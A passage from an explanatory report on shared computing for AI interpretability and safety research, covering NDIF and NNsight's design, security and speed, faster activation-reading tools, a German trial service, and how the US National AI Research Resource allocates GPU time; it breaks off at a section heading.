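Anthropic ran into this problem with Garçon, an internal tool its researchers described in 2021. Like NDIF, Garçon lets people inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it runs whatever code the researcher supplies. That code can do anything the surrounding program can, including changing the model for everyone else, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model.

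Separate copies are expensive. Ten researchers each running their own copy of Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits would occupy 160 GPUs, while one shared copy would need only 16. Anthropic can afford separate copies more easily than a university can. Its researchers also work for the same company and have some reason to trust one another. A public service has far fewer GPUs and must assume some users are careless or hostile.

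The intervention graph allows co-tenancy because it restricts what a user can ask the server to do. It contains only operations on the model's numbers, so it cannot open a file or contact another computer. Interleaving applies a user's changes only to that user's run and leaves the original computation graph unchanged. The published design also gives users a copy of the shared parameters to work with, so an experiment that changes parameters does not change the model for others.

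A separate check controls who may use which model. Some developers, including Meta, require people to accept a licence before downloading a model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. To submit a request, an NDIF user has to download the model's skeleton from Hugging Face, which provides it only to people with the developer's permission. NDIF therefore does not have to manage these permissions.

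The paper's evaluation measures speed, so its argument that sharing is safe relies on reasoning about the design. That reasoning is fairly convincing for accidents such as the forgotten parameter change, but less complete for deliberate abuse. A user could still submit a graph that contains only arithmetic but requires enough computation to slow the service down for everyone.

### From graphs to Python code

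The paper describes NNsight sending experiments as graphs, but the library no longer does this. In January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026), the paper's first author, submitted changes for version 0.5.16 that altered how the library packs an experiment for sending. According to the automated review attached to the changes, NNsight had been sending bytecode, the compiled form in which Python runs a program, and would now send the program's source code. Since the requests already contained Python code, the developers had stopped sending graphs at some earlier point.

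The January change solved a compatibility problem. Bytecode differs between Python versions, so a laptop with Python 3.10 could not reliably send an experiment to a server with Python 3.11. Either version can read source code, the text that the researcher wrote. The changes also added a command that compares the software on the researcher's computer with NDIF's and points out differences that might cause errors.

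The three lines of the truth experiment would look almost the same to a researcher. NNsight now extracts the block's source code, compresses it and sends it to NDIF, which returns a job number. The researcher sees the job's progress on screen and receives the saved values at the end, as before.

Sending code also makes new kinds of experiment possible. NDIF can pause a run, have the researcher's own computer carry out one step, and continue with the result, which could be useful if that step relies on private data. Researchers can also send modules they have written, so a long experiment need not fit into a single block. Ordinary Python is probably also more convenient for experiments that branch. When NNsight only records operations, it cannot evaluate an `if` condition that depends on activations, because those activations do not exist yet.

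However, the change removes the main reason to think that sharing was safe. Python code can open files, contact other computers and inspect the program that runs it, as the code in Garçon could, so NDIF has to restrict users by other means. The remote execution chapter of NDIF's manual for NNsight has a section on a "Python Module Whitelist". Such a whitelist specifies which software modules a user's code may load, and a sensible one would leave out those that give access to files or the network.

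A whitelist is a weaker barrier than a graph because Python code can often reach other parts of a program through objects it already has, without loading any module. Security engineers therefore tend to combine such lists with other protections, such as running each user's code in a separate process with very few permissions. NDIF does not appear to have described its current protections as fully as the 2024 paper described the original ones, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the current ones are as strong.

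The manual does describe one safeguard against accidents. A model running on vLLM can process several prompts together as a batch. NNsight divides the batch into groups and tracks which group belongs to which piece of intervention code. This should stop one experiment from changing another's activations by mistake, but it does not protect against deliberate interference.

For most safety research, the risks are probably tolerable. The models are public, so there are no secret parameters to steal, and the main dangers are corrupted results and leaks of unpublished work. Researchers can guard against corrupted results by occasionally repeating a run without any intervention and checking that the output has not changed. A laboratory with stricter requirements can install NDIF's public server software on its own machines, but it must supply the GPUs. The risks would be much more serious if a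 company used the same system to give outsiders access to a proprietary model.

### Who can use it, and with which models

NDIF is free, but its eligibility rules are slightly unclear. Its *Get Started* page describes all the models as open for public use, while its FAQ reserves the NSF-funded computers for people in research and education who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A researcher in Britain or India will therefore probably need a US collaborator. NNsight has no such restriction, so anyone can use it on their own hardware. Eligible NDIF users create an account through CILogon, which accepts university logins, and receive a key that identifies their requests.

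In June 2026, NDIF featured four models on its home page:

| Model | Parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Warm |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Warm |

"Hot" seems to mean that a model is always loaded and ready, and "warm" that NDIF loads it when somebody asks for it. Users can request other models too. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also shows OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, the older language model GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. If a model's developer has published checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training, NDIF can offer those as well, and researchers can use them to study when a behaviour first appears.

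The list closes much of the gap in size that the developers found in their own survey. A doctoral student without a GPU can now experiment inside Llama 3.1 405B. NDIF has done less to help academics study newer models. DeepSeek R1, the largest model on the home page, came out in January 2025, so it was about seventeen months old. The page did not feature the trillion-parameter models of 2026, no doubt partly because of the size of NDIF's machines.

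The project also provides tools for people who don't want to write NNsight code from scratch. The NNterp library gives corresponding parts of different models the same names, so researchers can run one method on several model families without rewriting it. Workbench needs no programming. NDIF (2025) released it as a public test version in October 2025 and advertised it as a way to explore a model with 405 billion parameters from a web browser. *NDIF*, a conference abstract that presents the tools to neuroscientists, recommends Workbench for quick exploration and teaching, and NNsight for causal experiments, which it compares to studying the brain by damaging or stimulating parts of it.

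## When is a shared model better than running your own copy?

A shared model suits researchers who run short experiments on a large model and spend most of their time studying the results. A project that would keep the GPUs busy for days needs its own copy. For projects in between, the choice depends on how long the model takes to load, how many people share it, and whether the shared machines can hold it.

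### Loading and running times

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the same experiment on NDIF and on a dedicated server with four H100s. They used OPT, a family of language models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and took 128 measurements of each.

The experiment was activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones carry a piece of information. Each batch contained 32 examples from a standard language task. In a typical example, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives a drink to somebody, and the model has to name Mary.

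| OPT model | Own server: load + run one batch | NDIF: set up + run one batch | Batches until own server is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 + 0.02 s | 0.15 + 0.54 s | 1 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 + 0.07 s | 0.41 + 0.63 s | 2 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 + 0.12 s | 0.36 + 0.49 s | 5 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 + 0.43 s | 0.37 + 0.77 s | 17 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 + 1.89 s | 0.42 + 2.74 s | 28 |

On the private server, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF had already loaded the models, so setup took less than half a second at every size. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that NDIF is faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. By the totals in the table, NDIF was also slightly faster at 1.3 billion, but its times at that size varied a good deal.

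NDIF saves time only because the model is already loaded. Each batch took longer on NDIF for every model size, because the request and the result have to travel over a network. The network added 0.3 to 0.6 seconds per batch for models up to 30 billion parameters and 0.85 seconds for the largest. The last column of the table is calculated from these averages. A private server loads the model once, and with the 66-billion-parameter model it makes up for the loading time after 28 batches. For Llama 3.1 70B, which took 44 seconds to load, the same calculation gives 114 batches, or about four and a half minutes of uninterrupted work. Researchers can reduce NDIF's delay by grouping several runs into a session, which NNsight sends as one request.

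NDIF saves a few minutes at most for someone with four idle H100s, but few academics are in that position. The tests also exclude the wait for GPUs on a university cluster and the first download of the parameters, both of which can take far longer than loading the model.

### Why Petals is slower at interventions

Petals, an older system, also lets people share large models, but without a central cluster. Volunteers each host a few layers on their own GPUs, and a prompt passes from one volunteer's machine to the next. Researchers' code stays on their own computers, so volunteers don't have to run strangers' programs.

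Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the two systems by installing private copies of both on a server with one RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, and connecting to it over a network that carried about 60 MB a second. The systems were about equally fast on plain inference, where both received an input and returned the activations of the final layer, so they sent similar amounts of data. NDIF was much faster on activation patching.

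Petals cannot change activations on the server, so it sends them to the researcher's computer, which alters them and sends them back before the model can continue. In Llama 3.1 70B, one layer produces 8,192 numbers for each token, or about 16 KB at 16 bits. For 32 sentences of twenty tokens, that is 10.5 MB, which takes 0.17 seconds to send in each direction at 60 MB a second. Trying the same patch in each of the model's 80 layers would take about 28 seconds for the transfers alone. NDIF makes the change on the server, calculates how far the answer has shifted, and sends back only that figure.

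The test probably overstates Petals' speed, because a single server has none of the delays between volunteers' machines. Still, a researcher who only wants a model's final output has little reason to choose NDIF for speed.

### What sharing costs

A private copy costs its user the full price of the GPUs for as long as the user reserves them, whether they are working or idle. With a shared copy, the groups divide the cost of hosting:

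cost to each group = (hourly cost × hours hosted ÷ number of groups) + (cost per experiment × number of experiments)

The cost per experiment covers things like storage and network traffic, and is usually small. Sharing also delays experiments, because they queue for the same GPUs.

ACCESS's *NCSA Delta GPU (Delta GPU)* lists the rates for Delta, the system that NDIF uses. ACCESS is a national programme that allocates time on American academic supercomputers, and it measures usage in units, not dollars. An hour on an A100 uses one unit, and an hour on an H200 uses three. A server with eight H200s, enough for Llama 3.1 405B, therefore uses 24 units an hour.

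A research group that reserves this server for three one-hour sessions a week pays 72 units. Keeping the model loaded all week costs 4,032 units, so a permanently hosted copy is cheaper only if at least 57 such groups share it. If each group would otherwise reserve the server for one eight-hour day a week, 22 groups are enough.

Now suppose each of the 57 groups runs 200 experiments a week, and each experiment takes ten seconds. A group with its own reservation would use the GPUs for 33 minutes and leave them idle for the rest of its three hours. Together, the groups would keep a shared server busy 19 per cent of the time. If requests arrive at random and the server handles them one by one, queueing theory gives the average wait:

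wait = u × s ÷ 2(1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the server is busy and s is the length of an experiment. If u is 0.19 and s is ten seconds, the wait is just over one second. If u rises to 0.9, the wait is 45 seconds. Real waits would vary more, since most of the groups would work during the same hours of the day.

A project that needs the GPUs for a whole week gains nothing from sharing. It uses 4,032 units on either system, and on a shared server it would leave no time for anyone else. Eight GPUs for a week is 1,344 GPU-hours, which costs about $2,700 at $2 an hour for a rented H100. H200s would cost more, but a well-funded project could still afford them.

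Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also measured how waiting times grow when many people send requests at once. They simulated up to 100 users of Llama 3.1 8B on a single 48 GB GPU, each requesting the output of one random layer. The median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users, and response times became less predictable. At that time, NDIF ran requests one after another. The team planned to process several users' requests as one batch, which should make response times grow more slowly.

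NDIF is free, so an individual researcher has to weigh only the waiting time and the limits of the service. NSF pays for the hosting, so the number of groups that use it matters to NSF. NDIF advertises more than 1,200 members in its online community, but that figure doesn't show how many groups regularly use the GPUs.

### What fits on NDIF's machines

NDIF runs on H200 and A40 servers in Delta, according to its description of the service. An unofficial copy of its home page lists one H200 server and six A40 servers. These counts are plausible because NDIF would be using a small part of Delta, which has eight H200 servers and a hundred A40 servers of these kinds, according to NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network*.

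The large server's eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total. If 80 per cent of that is available for parameters, as in the earlier calculations, that leaves about 902 GB. Each of the smaller servers has four 48 GB A40s, or 192 GB in total, which is enough for Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits but not for anything much larger.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Highest precision that fits in 902 GB |
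|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 794 GB | 397 GB | 199 GB | 16 bits |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB | 16 bits |
| DeepSeek R1 (671 billion) | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB | 8 bits |
| Inkling, Mistral Large 4 (1 trillion each) | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 4 bits |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | None |

NDIF's machines can therefore hold most of these models in some form. vLLM's developers note that Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is available in 16-bit and 4-bit versions. Only the 4-bit version would fit. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits would leave 128 GB of memory for everything else, which might be enough for short prompts and few users. Kimi K3 needs a second H200 server even at 4 bits. Delta has seven more of these servers, so the obstacle is NDIF's share of Delta.

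The limit is tighter in practice because there is only one large server. Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits and DeepSeek R1 at 8 bits together need 1,481 GB, so NDIF cannot keep both loaded at these precisions. This is probably why it seems to load each only on request. Someone who needs DeepSeek R1 may have to wait until other users have finished with Llama.

The speed tests make a weaker case for sharing the largest models. NDIF's set-up time was negligible in those tests because the models were already in memory, and the largest ones are not. Loading the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 would take about four minutes at the speed Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured for the 70B version, but that wait is still much less trouble than finding eight H200s to run your own copy.

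### Faster tools for private copies

Programs such as vLLM and SGLang run language models much faster than Hugging Face's Transformers library, which most interpretability tools rely on. These programs gain speed partly by processing many users' requests together and fixing the sequence of calculations in advance, which makes it harder to read or change activations as the model runs. Several teams have recently found ways to read and change activations while still running models quickly.

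Alan Cooney developed vLLM-Lens, an addition to vLLM that was released in April 2026 and whose code is in a UK government repository (PyPI, *vLLM-lens*). In August, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, released interp-engine, which Lin (2026, *Introducing*) presents as the software behind the site. DMI-Lib works with both vLLM and Transformers (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*). The interpretability company Goodfire modified SGLang for its own research (Goodfire, *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*). A university team built another tool for models split across several GPUs (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026, *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*).

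In each case, the people who built the tool also ran the test.

| Tool | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | OPT-30B on one GPU of the Isambard cluster; 1,000 answers, reading one layer | 8 times as fast as Transformers, 11 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version, 45 times as fast as TransformerLens |
| interp-engine | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Over 40 times the throughput of Transformers |
| DMI-Lib | Models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on one H100; 500 requests from each of two datasets | 0.4 to 6.8 per cent overhead |
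| Goodfire's system | Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion parameters) on servers with eight GPUs | 14,000 tokens a second per server |
| Desai and colleagues' tool | Llama 3.1 8B on four A6000s | Up to 41 times as fast as an existing tool that they rebuilt |

The speedups are large mostly because the older software is slow. In Desai and colleagues' test, the rebuilt tool ran at only 0.6 tokens a second because it reran the model for each layer. Their figures for other models may not be real measurements, because the table's caption still contains a reminder to replace dummy values with measured results. Interp-engine had a smaller lead in another demonstration, where it completed a single answer about seven times as fast as Transformers.

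The vLLM-Lens developers say they had tuned it on the cluster where they tested it. They did not test NNsight's remote mode, so the result doesn't show whether vLLM-Lens is faster than NDIF. A newer version of NNsight was already in development, and in a provisional test it was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four.

Yu and colleagues also tested NNsight on a private H100, where it added 21 to 57 per cent overhead when they read one point per layer and 54 to 71 per cent when they read seven. This is compatible with Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' earlier finding that NNsight was about as fast as three other interpretability libraries, because Yu and colleagues compared it with a model running without any such tool. In their seven-point test, ordinary PyTorch code for reading activations also added 34 to 60 per cent. DMI-Lib avoids most of this overhead by copying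 activations to a separate area of GPU memory and moving them out in the background. But it can only read activations, so it cannot replace NNsight in experiments that change them, such as the one that turned "truth" into "lie".

Other fast tools make similar trade-offs. VLLM-Lens works only on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Its PyPI page recommends NNsight or TransformerLens to anyone who needs more built-in flexibility. Interp-engine, by contrast, can read or change activations at 34 kinds of location. Lin reports that Neuronpedia checked interp-engine's outputs for more than 50 models against other tools and found errors in some of those tools. For research, this checking may matter more than the gain in speed.

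A group with fast software and the necessary hardware can study models beyond NDIF's present range. vLLM-Lens ran three lie detectors on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on sixteen H100s.

Goodfire's project is an example of work that does not belong on a shared server. The company needed one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Ten servers collected the activations in six hours. At the same speed per server, the job would have made NDIF's only H200 server unavailable to everyone else for two and a half days. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB, which would take more than six days to download at 60 MB a second, so the autoencoder would have to be trained next to the model.

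Shared services can adopt the faster software too. If a server spends 90 per cent of its time running ten-second experiments, doubling its speed cuts the average wait from 45 seconds to about two seconds, as long as people do not send more requests as a result.

### A European trial

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether others can set up a service like NDIF. A team at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany installed NDIF's public software on a server with eight A6000 GPUs and invited interpretability researchers to use it for free in a trial from 12 May to 25 June 2025. Twenty-nine people applied, and the team chose sixteen from seven countries.

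The server hosted three models. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, occupied one GPU. Two versions of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, occupied two and five GPUs respectively. The software could not place two models on the same GPU, so GPT-2 small had a 48 GB card to itself, though it needs only about a quarter of a gigabyte at 16 bits. At that precision, the parameters of all three models would fill about 41 per cent of the server's memory. The models needed some of the remaining memory to run, but Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that much of the remainder was wasted.

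Use grew slowly at first, then rose to more than 700 requests on one day in late June. Even at ten seconds each, those requests would add up to only about two hours of work. A service with sixteen users leaves expensive GPUs idle most of the time, much as a private reservation does.

The participants complained most about moving data. Downloads of activations took up to half an hour, far longer than the experiments in NDIF's speed tests. Models occasionally froze, and some crashed when their parameters were spread over several GPUs. Participants wanted the software to retry failed requests automatically, let them switch models during a session, and run several steps of an analysis on the server, which would reduce downloads.

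Those who gave feedback still rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, and about half estimated that the service saved them 10 to 30 per cent of their time. But few participants responded, and those who found the service useless were perhaps less likely to.

The participants' choice of models is more informative than their ratings. They mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally used the 70-billion-parameter one. A single good GPU can run either of the smaller models, and several people asked for more small ones, such as Qwen and Gemma 3. Some participants may have had no GPU, and a six-week trial favours quick experiments. But the result suggests that convenience attracts people to a shared service at least as much as the chance to study a model they could not otherwise run.

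Heithoff and colleagues also tried to run the service on a supercomputer at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, where they had access to eight AMD GPUs with 192 GB of memory each. Most of the code worked on the AMD chips with small changes. The bigger problem was the supercomputer's rules, which banned the software that NDIF uses to package its components, for security reasons, and let jobs use GPUs only for fixed periods. A shared model has to stay loaded between requests, so it needs machines that a computing centre is willing to set aside permanently.

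## How does the US National AI Research Resource give out computing time?

NSF runs the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a matching service that finds researchers computing time on machines owned by universities, federal laboratories and companies. A team submits a request of up to three pages and, if reviewers approve it, receives an allocation to use within a year. Unlike NDIF users, who find a model already loaded, NAIRR users normally have to set up the model and software themselves. A well-planned request can secure enough time for serious work on open-weight models. However, NAIRR's newest GPUs would need more than twenty years to repeat the Grok 4 training run, even if nobody else used them.

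### From task force to operations centre

In a 2020 law, Congress told NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force on a shared resource for AI research. The task force began work in June 2021 and delivered its final report in January 2023. It proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years, most of it for computing and other resources, but Congress has never provided money on that scale.

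NSF started with a pilot in January 2024, which it described as a two-year proof of concept. NSF and the Department of Energy chose 35 projects for the first round, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF, DOE Announce Selection of 35 National AI Research Resource Pilot Projects*. President Trump later revoked the Biden executive order that had launched the pilot, but an NSF spokesman confirmed to FedScoop in 2025 that the pilot had continued (*Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*).

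The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, but NSF kept it open while looking for a permanent operator. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced that it was awarding the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

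According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the new centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computing time, train and support users, build a single website for them, and gradually take over the pilot's work. Its listed duties do not include buying computers. The award comes to $7 million a year, while the task force's plan, which included the machines, averaged more than $430 million a year.

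### Who pays for the machines

NSF pays for most of the machines from other budgets. Its Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which funds shared computing for every science, spent $249 million on about 380 awards in fiscal year 2025, according to an NSF presentation (2026). NSF pays for the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a large new system that TACC leads, from a separate account for major construction.

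Some of the money went to AI hardware. ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research* reports that NSF used the pilot to expand the two systems at NCSA in Illinois. The additions included 208 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each with an H100-generation GPU. The Department of Energy offers time on experimental AI machines at Argonne National Laboratory. Other agencies mainly provide data and advice.

Companies donate computing time, credits and software. NSF lists what they promised during the pilot, and *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows what researchers could still request in January 2026.

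| Company | Promise | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud | Cloud on pause |
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure cloud credits, with access to leading models | Available |
| Voltage Park | 1 million H100 GPU-hours | Available |
| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 projects | On pause |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects | Available |
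| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change | Available |

Google's cloud was also paused. Dahan and colleagues do not explain why, but the pilot had warned from the start that it might withdraw resources once projects used up a donation. Voltage Park's gift would cost about $2 million at the usual rental price of an H100. As NSF describes them, the OpenAI and Anthropic offers do not include internal access.

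The machines have changed a great deal since 2024. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's first six computing resources together equalled about 5,000 H100s. But Summit, an Energy Department supercomputer a few months from retirement, provided 87.5 per cent of that. The other five equalled roughly 600 H100s, and NAIRR could use only part of their computing time.

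By January 2026, researchers could apply for time on five newer systems with a total of 1,360 H100-generation GPUs. TACC's Vista had 608, NCSA's DeltaAI had 456, San Diego's Expanse AI had 136, and Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh and Anvil AI at Purdue University had 80 each. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1,300 times that total at the end of 2025.

### How to apply

NAIRR offers four kinds of project:

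| Type | Purpose | Request | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Resources | Most research | Up to three pages | Decision within three months; up to a year of use |
| Educational Resources | Courses and training | Up to three pages | Similar to research |
| Start-Up Projects | Trying out a machine, or a short study | Online form and an optional page | Decision within two weeks; up to three months of use |
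| Deep Partnerships | Working closely with a company | Depends on the company | Varies |

The work must involve AI. The project leader and every other user must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, but they need not be US citizens to use most of the machines. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists universities, non-profits, government agencies, and start-ups with federal grants as eligible. A non-profit safety organisation in California can apply, but a university in Britain cannot. NDIF appears more flexible, since a US collaborator is enough.

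Reviewers meet about once a month, and at least two of them assess each research request. They consider how well the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the team can start soon and has the right experience, whether the method is feasible, why the project needs NAIRR, and whether the team has justified the amount it wants.

A committee then matches successful projects to machines and may change the amount or machine they requested. Every provider, including the companies, has a representative on this committee. A researcher who plans to look for flaws in a company's model may not want that company's staff to read the proposal. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask NAIRR to hide their requests from the private partners, but this doesn't help someone who needs credits to use the company's model.

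NAIRR requires all results to be open and publishes each project's title and abstract. Most academics would publish their results anyway, but the requirement could be a problem for a team studying, for example, how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards against helping to make weapons, because the full method might be dangerous to publish.

### How much computing time a project gets

NAIRR does not appear to publish an average allocation. The best indication comes from the sample requests used to teach applicants in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025).

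In one sample, a team asked for 18,000 node-hours on a system it described as having four A100s per node, which is 72,000 GPU-hours. The team said earlier experiments had taken 500 to 2,000 GPU-hours, but it didn't say how many such experiments it planned. Michael and Middelkoop criticise the request because a reviewer cannot work out the total from the experiments.

They rate another request as excellent. That team planned 200 training runs and knew from its published work that one run took about 500 hours on an A100. It divided the work between A100s and a machine with Intel's Gaudi accelerators. The figures fit an even split, with the Gaudi runs taking half as long:

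100 runs × 500 hours = 50,000 A100-hours

100 runs × 250 hours = 25,000 Gaudi-hours

The applicants estimated that H100s would be about twice as fast as A100s, so the A100 part of the request equals roughly 25,000 H100-hours. That much time would cost about $50,000 to rent and would keep Llama 3.1 405B loaded on sixteen H100s for 65 days, which is more than enough for most interpretability projects.

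Projects can also ask for credits alone. A team that ran a public data service asked for $16,000 to use OpenAI's GPT-4o for a year. Each month, it expected to send 50 million tokens at $5 per million and receive 75 million at $15 per million. Michael and Middelkoop call this request excellent too, although the team gave the monthly cost as $1,335 when it should be $1,375. Judging by the cost of running the Artificial Analysis tests on Kimi K3, a safety group could run about six broad sets of behavioural tests for $16,000.

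Actual awards can be much smaller. The biochemist David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, received 5,000 hours on TACC's Lonestar system, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

The 1,360 newer GPUs could supply 11.9 million GPU-hours a year if they ran non-stop. NSF's published totals rose from over 600 projects to over 800 in roughly six months of 2026, which suggests about 400 new projects a year. If these projects shared all the newer GPUs equally, each would get about 30,000 GPU-hours, which is an estimated ceiling for the average. The actual average is probably far lower because researchers in other sciences use the same machines.

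### How long it takes

Getting computing time can take almost four months. Dahan and colleagues say that applicants hear the result within three months and then wait one to three weeks for access to the machine. The stated timetable was shorter in 2024, when Argonne told applicants that anyone who applied by the 15th would have a decision by the end of the month.

NAIRR does not seem to have published how many requests it rejects or how far demand exceeds supply. CSET noted in 2024 that many of the machines were already near capacity, which suggests that reviewers have to reject or reduce some requests. Without these figures, people outside the programme can't tell whether good safety proposals usually succeed.

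Waiting is a particular problem for exploratory research. An interpretability researcher may find something odd in one model and want to look for it in three others the next day. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report, warned that approving each project separately works poorly for short, frequent AI experiments. Researchers preferred university machines, where a laboratory may keep its share for years. The report suggested that a national resource could approve time for a whole research theme, or for a laboratory over a longer period.

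NAIRR has since added Start-Up Projects, which partly solve the problem. The two-week wait is tolerable, and the team can use the trial to measure how much computing time a full project needs. But NAIRR caps the computing time for these projects and limits each to one machine, so a larger study still has to go through the monthly reviews.

An allocation also covers only computing. The team needs a separate grant to pay its students, and grants have become harder to win. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that NSF funded 19 per cent of proposals in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 26 per cent. According to Government Executive, NSF also began cancelling many existing grants in April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes.

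### How many projects NAIRR has supported

In September 2026, NSF said the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, while Bruch, who writes for the San Diego centre, reported about 900 research teams and educators. Bruch's figure includes people who used NAIRR for teaching, whereas NSF counts students and other users separately from its 800 projects. About a hundred educators would account for the difference, although both numbers are approximate and a single team may hold several projects.

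The number of teams has grown quickly. NSF reported over 400 when it invited bids to run the operations centre, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reported more than 600 teams and 6,000 students in spring 2026. These totals are a poor measure of computing power, because a three-month trial on one machine counts as one project, as does a year of large training runs. When they announced the award, neither NSF nor the San Diego centre set a target for the number of future projects or promised a larger budget for NAIRR's machines.

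### How much priority safety research has

Safety was the pilot's main theme at first. In its initial call for proposals, the NAIRR Pilot gave preference to research on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". It named five aims:

- testing and verifying AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which somebody designs an input to make a model fail
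- assuring that models act in line with society's values and obey safety guarantees

Medicine, the environment and education came second. The call would have suited nearly all the safety work described earlier, although the pilot expected teams to finish within six months.

This preference lasted only one call. When the pilot opened to a wider range of research in May 2024, AI safety, reliability, security and privacy together formed one of its thirteen focus areas. Others included cancer treatment and manufacturing.

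By September 2025, NAIRR had cut the list to six areas, and it no longer included the word "safety". The area closest to safety covers AI methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust". NSF also names interpretability, security and trust as one of NAIRR's four main goals.

Safety research still fits the new wording, which mentions interpretability by name. A team that tests models for deception could also reasonably describe its subject as trust. But reviewers no longer have a reason to prefer a safety project over one on drug discovery. NAIRR does not seem to report how many projects concern safety, though anyone could count them using the published abstracts.

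NSF chose five projects to illustrate NAIRR's first two years. Two concern safety or security. One is NDIF, which used NAIRR resources on DeltaAI, and the other is a study of hidden malicious code in the output of AI coding assistants. The remaining three identify farm pests, plan cancer treatment and test how well AI can untie knots. Agencies pick such examples for publicity, so they are weak evidence of how NAIRR divides its computing time.

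Federal policy now favours using AI for science. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the San Diego centre, told Bruch that the operations centre is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The Energy Department opened a single Genesis call worth $293 million in March 2026, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, more than eight times the operations centre's five-year award. Applicants had about six weeks to meet the first deadline. Safety researchers may benefit from better machines and software, but they will probably compete with many more scientists for computing time.

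### Congress, regional hubs and Nexus

NAIRR has no law of its own, so its future depends heavily on NSF and the administration. The CREATE AI Act would establish it in law. The House Science Committee approved an earlier version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but Congress did not pass it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced the current House bill, H.R. 2385, in March 2025. Four senators from both parties introduced its companion, S. 4441, in April 2026. FedScoop reports that the Senate bill would provide computing, data, training and places to test AI systems. The bill also includes "structured access to AI models", which could matter to safety researchers if it extended to the internals of proprietary models.

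The House Science Committee approved the House bill 29–0 on 25 June 2026, after adding a requirement that NAIRR's resources work together. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte argued that without public resources, advanced AI research might happen only inside large companies. LegiScan's *US HB2385* showed no further action by early September.

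Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan on a broader draft that includes NAIRR. Roll Call reports that the draft would override many state AI laws, which could make it much harder to pass. Even if Congress passes a separate NAIRR law, it will still have to approve funding each year.

In August 2026, NSF announced $100 million for another programme, the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which universities will work with state and local governments, companies and charities to widen access to computing. NSF wants the operations centre to coordinate with these hubs. The hub programme's stated purpose is scientific discovery with AI, so a safety group's chances of getting computing time may depend on what its local hub chooses to support.

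Georgia Tech's new supercomputer, Nexus, will also support NAIRR. NSF invested $20 million in it, and at least 90 per cent of its capacity will go to researchers across the country, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine*. Researchers apply through ACCESS, the older national allocation programme. This may soon change, because NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027 and the operations centre is still working out how a permanent NAIRR will operate.

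### Does NAIRR strengthen the cloud companies?

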